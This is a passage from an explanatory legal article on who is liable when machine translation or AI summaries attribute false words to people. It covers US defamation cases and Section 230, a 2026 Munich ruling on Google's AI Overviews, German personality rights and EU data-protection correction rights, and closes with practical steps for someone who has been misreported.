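Starbuck had sued Meta over similar errors but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal. No later American ruling appears to have held an AI developer liable for defamation after a trial. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, so it may avoid the lack of damages that helped defeat Walters.

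### Do these rulings cover false quotations?

*Walters* and *Starbuck* both concern false statements about a person, such as an accusation of embezzlement. *Masson* helps extend them to words falsely attributed to a person, because it treats a false quotation as a possible injury to the supposed speaker. But false statements about a person and false quotations differ in ways that could change the result.

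The warnings that protected OpenAI might not protect a translation service. Riehl had reason to distrust ChatGPT and could look for the lawsuit himself, but Marta's neighbour can't read the Spanish, so she needs the translation and can't check it herself. In the museum experiment described earlier, visitors who knew no Spanish noticed none of the errors. A small "translated automatically" label may prepare readers for awkward grammar, but few would conclude from it that a friendly comment had become an insult.

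Publication should often be easier to prove for a translated post than for a chatbot's answer, because the answer may have only one reader, while the post can reach everyone who uses the site in that language. The platform may also have records of who opened the post. A voicemail transcript that only the recipient sees presents a problem closer to the one in *Walters*.

Cason's reasoning on negligence would help translation companies, because knowing that software sometimes adds insults is different from knowing that it added one to Marta's comment. A plaintiff would have a better argument with evidence that the company ignored a cheap and effective safeguard. MinTox, which removed most of the added toxicity in its tests, might support that argument, though a company could reply that MinTox sometimes softens real insults.

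Starbuck's letters suggest another way to prove fault. If Marta reports the translation and the site leaves it up, the site can no longer claim ignorance. But she can only report an error she knows about. If an automated form handles her complaint, a court may have to decide whether anybody at the company knew about the error.

### Whose words are a platform's translation?

Even a plaintiff who can prove fault may be barred by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel, the victim can generally sue the user but not the platform. The law doesn't protect a platform for information it creates itself, even in part.

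A translation has elements of both. The user wrote the post, but the platform's software chose the words in the other language. No published ruling appears to have decided which matters more for automatic translation. *Walters* and *Starbuck* don't help, because neither case was resolved on Section 230 grounds.

A platform could start with the text of the law, which includes software that can "translate content" in its list of covered tools. It could also cite two federal appeals court decisions:

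- In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together text about two court cases, so that a man appeared to be involved in one about indecency with a child. The court protected Google, whose software had shortened and displayed other people's text.
- In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), search engines had turned location information from fraudulent locksmiths into points on a map. The court regarded this as a neutral way of presenting information that the locksmiths had supplied.

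The misreported person can answer each of these arguments. The list of tools determines which services the law covers, not who created a particular sentence, and "translate" in that list may have meant converting computer formats. The words in the search result all came from existing documents, whereas Facebook's software produced "attack them".

A hypothetical example in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), decided by another federal appeals court, is better for the plaintiff. A user writes that a named person did not steal a work of art. The website keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling, but loses it if it deletes "not" and so creates a libel. A translation that turns a harmless message into a threat resembles that deletion. The platform might reply that the court was thinking of a human editor and that the platform's software treats every post alike.

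The purpose of Section 230 also favours the misreported person. The law directs a victim towards the person who wrote the harmful words. When a machine misreports someone, the supposed author is the victim, so the construction worker in the "good morning" case would have had no one else to sue.

These arguments lead to different answers for different errors:

| Translation | Strength of the platform's claim to protection |
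|---|---|
| It accurately translates a user's libel about someone else | Strong, because the user supplied the libel |
| It picks the wrong meaning of a word, as with *perra* | Uncertain, because the user supplied the word but not the insult |
| It invents an accusation, as in the Modi mistranslation | Weak, because nothing in the post supports it |

Generated text probably has even less protection under Section 230. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text composed by AI goes beyond the activities the law covers, though the Court did not decide the question. A newspaper that puts a chatbot's quotation in its own article can't use Section 230 as a defense for that article, because the newspaper is its author.

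Losing the protection would not make a platform liable. The plaintiff would still have to prove defamation, including fault.

### A German court treats AI summaries as Google's own words

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google in a related case. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. The court held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*).

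According to the headnotes to LG München I (2026), the summaries in Google's AI Overviews are Google's own content, so it can't use the protection that European law gives to companies that host other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the reasons: the summaries use their own wording, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them as ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google has contested the ruling.

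Although the case concerned statements about companies rather than false quotations, its reasoning fits a translation that invents an accusation, because the wording is new and the claim has no source. The reasoning fits an accurate translation much less well, because the content comes from the user.

German courts have for decades protected people against false quotations under the general right of personality, which covers a person's reputation and their control over how they present themselves. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an award of damages to Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a magazine published an invented interview with her.

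The same court considered false quotations again in 1980, after a television commentator misquoted the novelist Heinrich Böll. It reasoned that a quotation is a particularly sharp weapon because it uses the person as a witness against themselves. A critic who offers one interpretation of an ambiguous remark must make clear that it is an interpretation. The Supreme Court later took a similar position in *Masson*, where it rejected "rational interpretation".

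German law is more useful to a misreported person in two ways. A false quotation can violate the right of personality even if its content is not disgraceful, so that right could cover a bland invention like the one attributed to Shambaugh. A court can also order someone to stop publishing a falsehood without finding them at fault, which removes the main obstacle in the American cases. Compensation generally requires both fault and a serious violation. No court appears to have combined the Munich court's view of AI summaries with the older law on false quotations yet.

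England is less favourable to a claimant if few people read the words falsely attributed to them, because the claimant must prove that the publication caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Inforrm, a media law blog, argues that proving this would be difficult if only one person saw the output and did not believe it. It also considers it an open question who the publisher of an AI-generated statement is.

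### False words as inaccurate personal data

European data protection law also requires organisations to keep the information they process about identifiable people accurate, and it lets those people ask for errors to be corrected. A sentence displayed as Marta's comment is information about her, so she could ask the website to correct it.

The site might reply that its record is accurate because the software did produce that sentence. The EU Court of Justice's decision in *Nowak* (2017), about a candidate's written answers in a professional examination, suggests an answer. The Court said that candidates can't use data protection law to correct their wrong answers, because those answers accurately record what they knew. But the record could be inaccurate if the examiners mixed up the papers and attributed one candidate's answers to another. A false translation is like the mixed-up paper because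 it attributes words to a person who never said them.

In *Deldits* (2025), a transgender refugee asked Hungary to correct the gender in its asylum register. The Court ruled that accuracy depends on why an authority collected the information. It also held that the authority could ask for relevant evidence but could not demand proof of surgery. A translated comment is meant to tell readers what its author wrote, so its accuracy should be judged against the original. Marta's Spanish text should be enough evidence.

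Another 2025 decision, *Russmedia*, concerned a false advertisement on a Romanian website that a woman appeared to have published herself. Someone else had posted it, and it presented her as offering sexual services. The Court of Justice held that the website was responsible for its processing of her data and could not avoid its data protection duties by calling itself a mere host. A person wrote the false text in that case, but a platform that writes the false words itself would seem to have a weaker excuse.

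These rights may be of little use against a newspaper, because EU countries must make exceptions to protect journalism. They also generally do not apply to a private person who shares a screenshot with friends. Even if a company corrects one output, its software may produce the same error the next time somebody asks.

### What a person can get

The available remedies depend on where the person can sue:

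| Remedy | United States | Germany and EU data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Usually voluntary | A German court can order one, and data protection law gives a right to request one |
| Removal | Platforms often agree, but courts are reluctant to restrict speech, especially before a final ruling | An injunction, with fines for disobedience |
| Apology | Usually voluntary | Usually voluntary |
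| Damages | Require fault and often proof of harm | Require a serious violation of personality rights, or proven harm from a breach of data protection law |

A correction and an apology are the most realistic results. Facebook, WeChat and Meta all apologised in the translation cases described earlier, but the reports do not mention damages. A lawsuit can cost far more than a person could expect to recover for a comment that a few people saw.

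The person should save the evidence immediately, because the software can produce a different output the next day. They need a dated screenshot of the false words, the original message or recording, and the names of people who saw the output. They can then send the company a written request that identifies the exact sentence, explains what they really said, and asks for a correction. Under EU law, the company normally has a month to respond.

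This request is worth making even if the company seems unlikely to answer. It may get the words removed, and if they appear again, it can be evidence that the company knew about the error. As Walters found, failing to ask can also rule out punitive damages. Waiting is risky because many American states allow only a year to sue for defamation.

The request should also ask the company to notify anyone it can identify who received the false words. The neighbour might never look at the page again, so removing Marta's translated comment would not repair their friendship, but a short message with the correct translation might.
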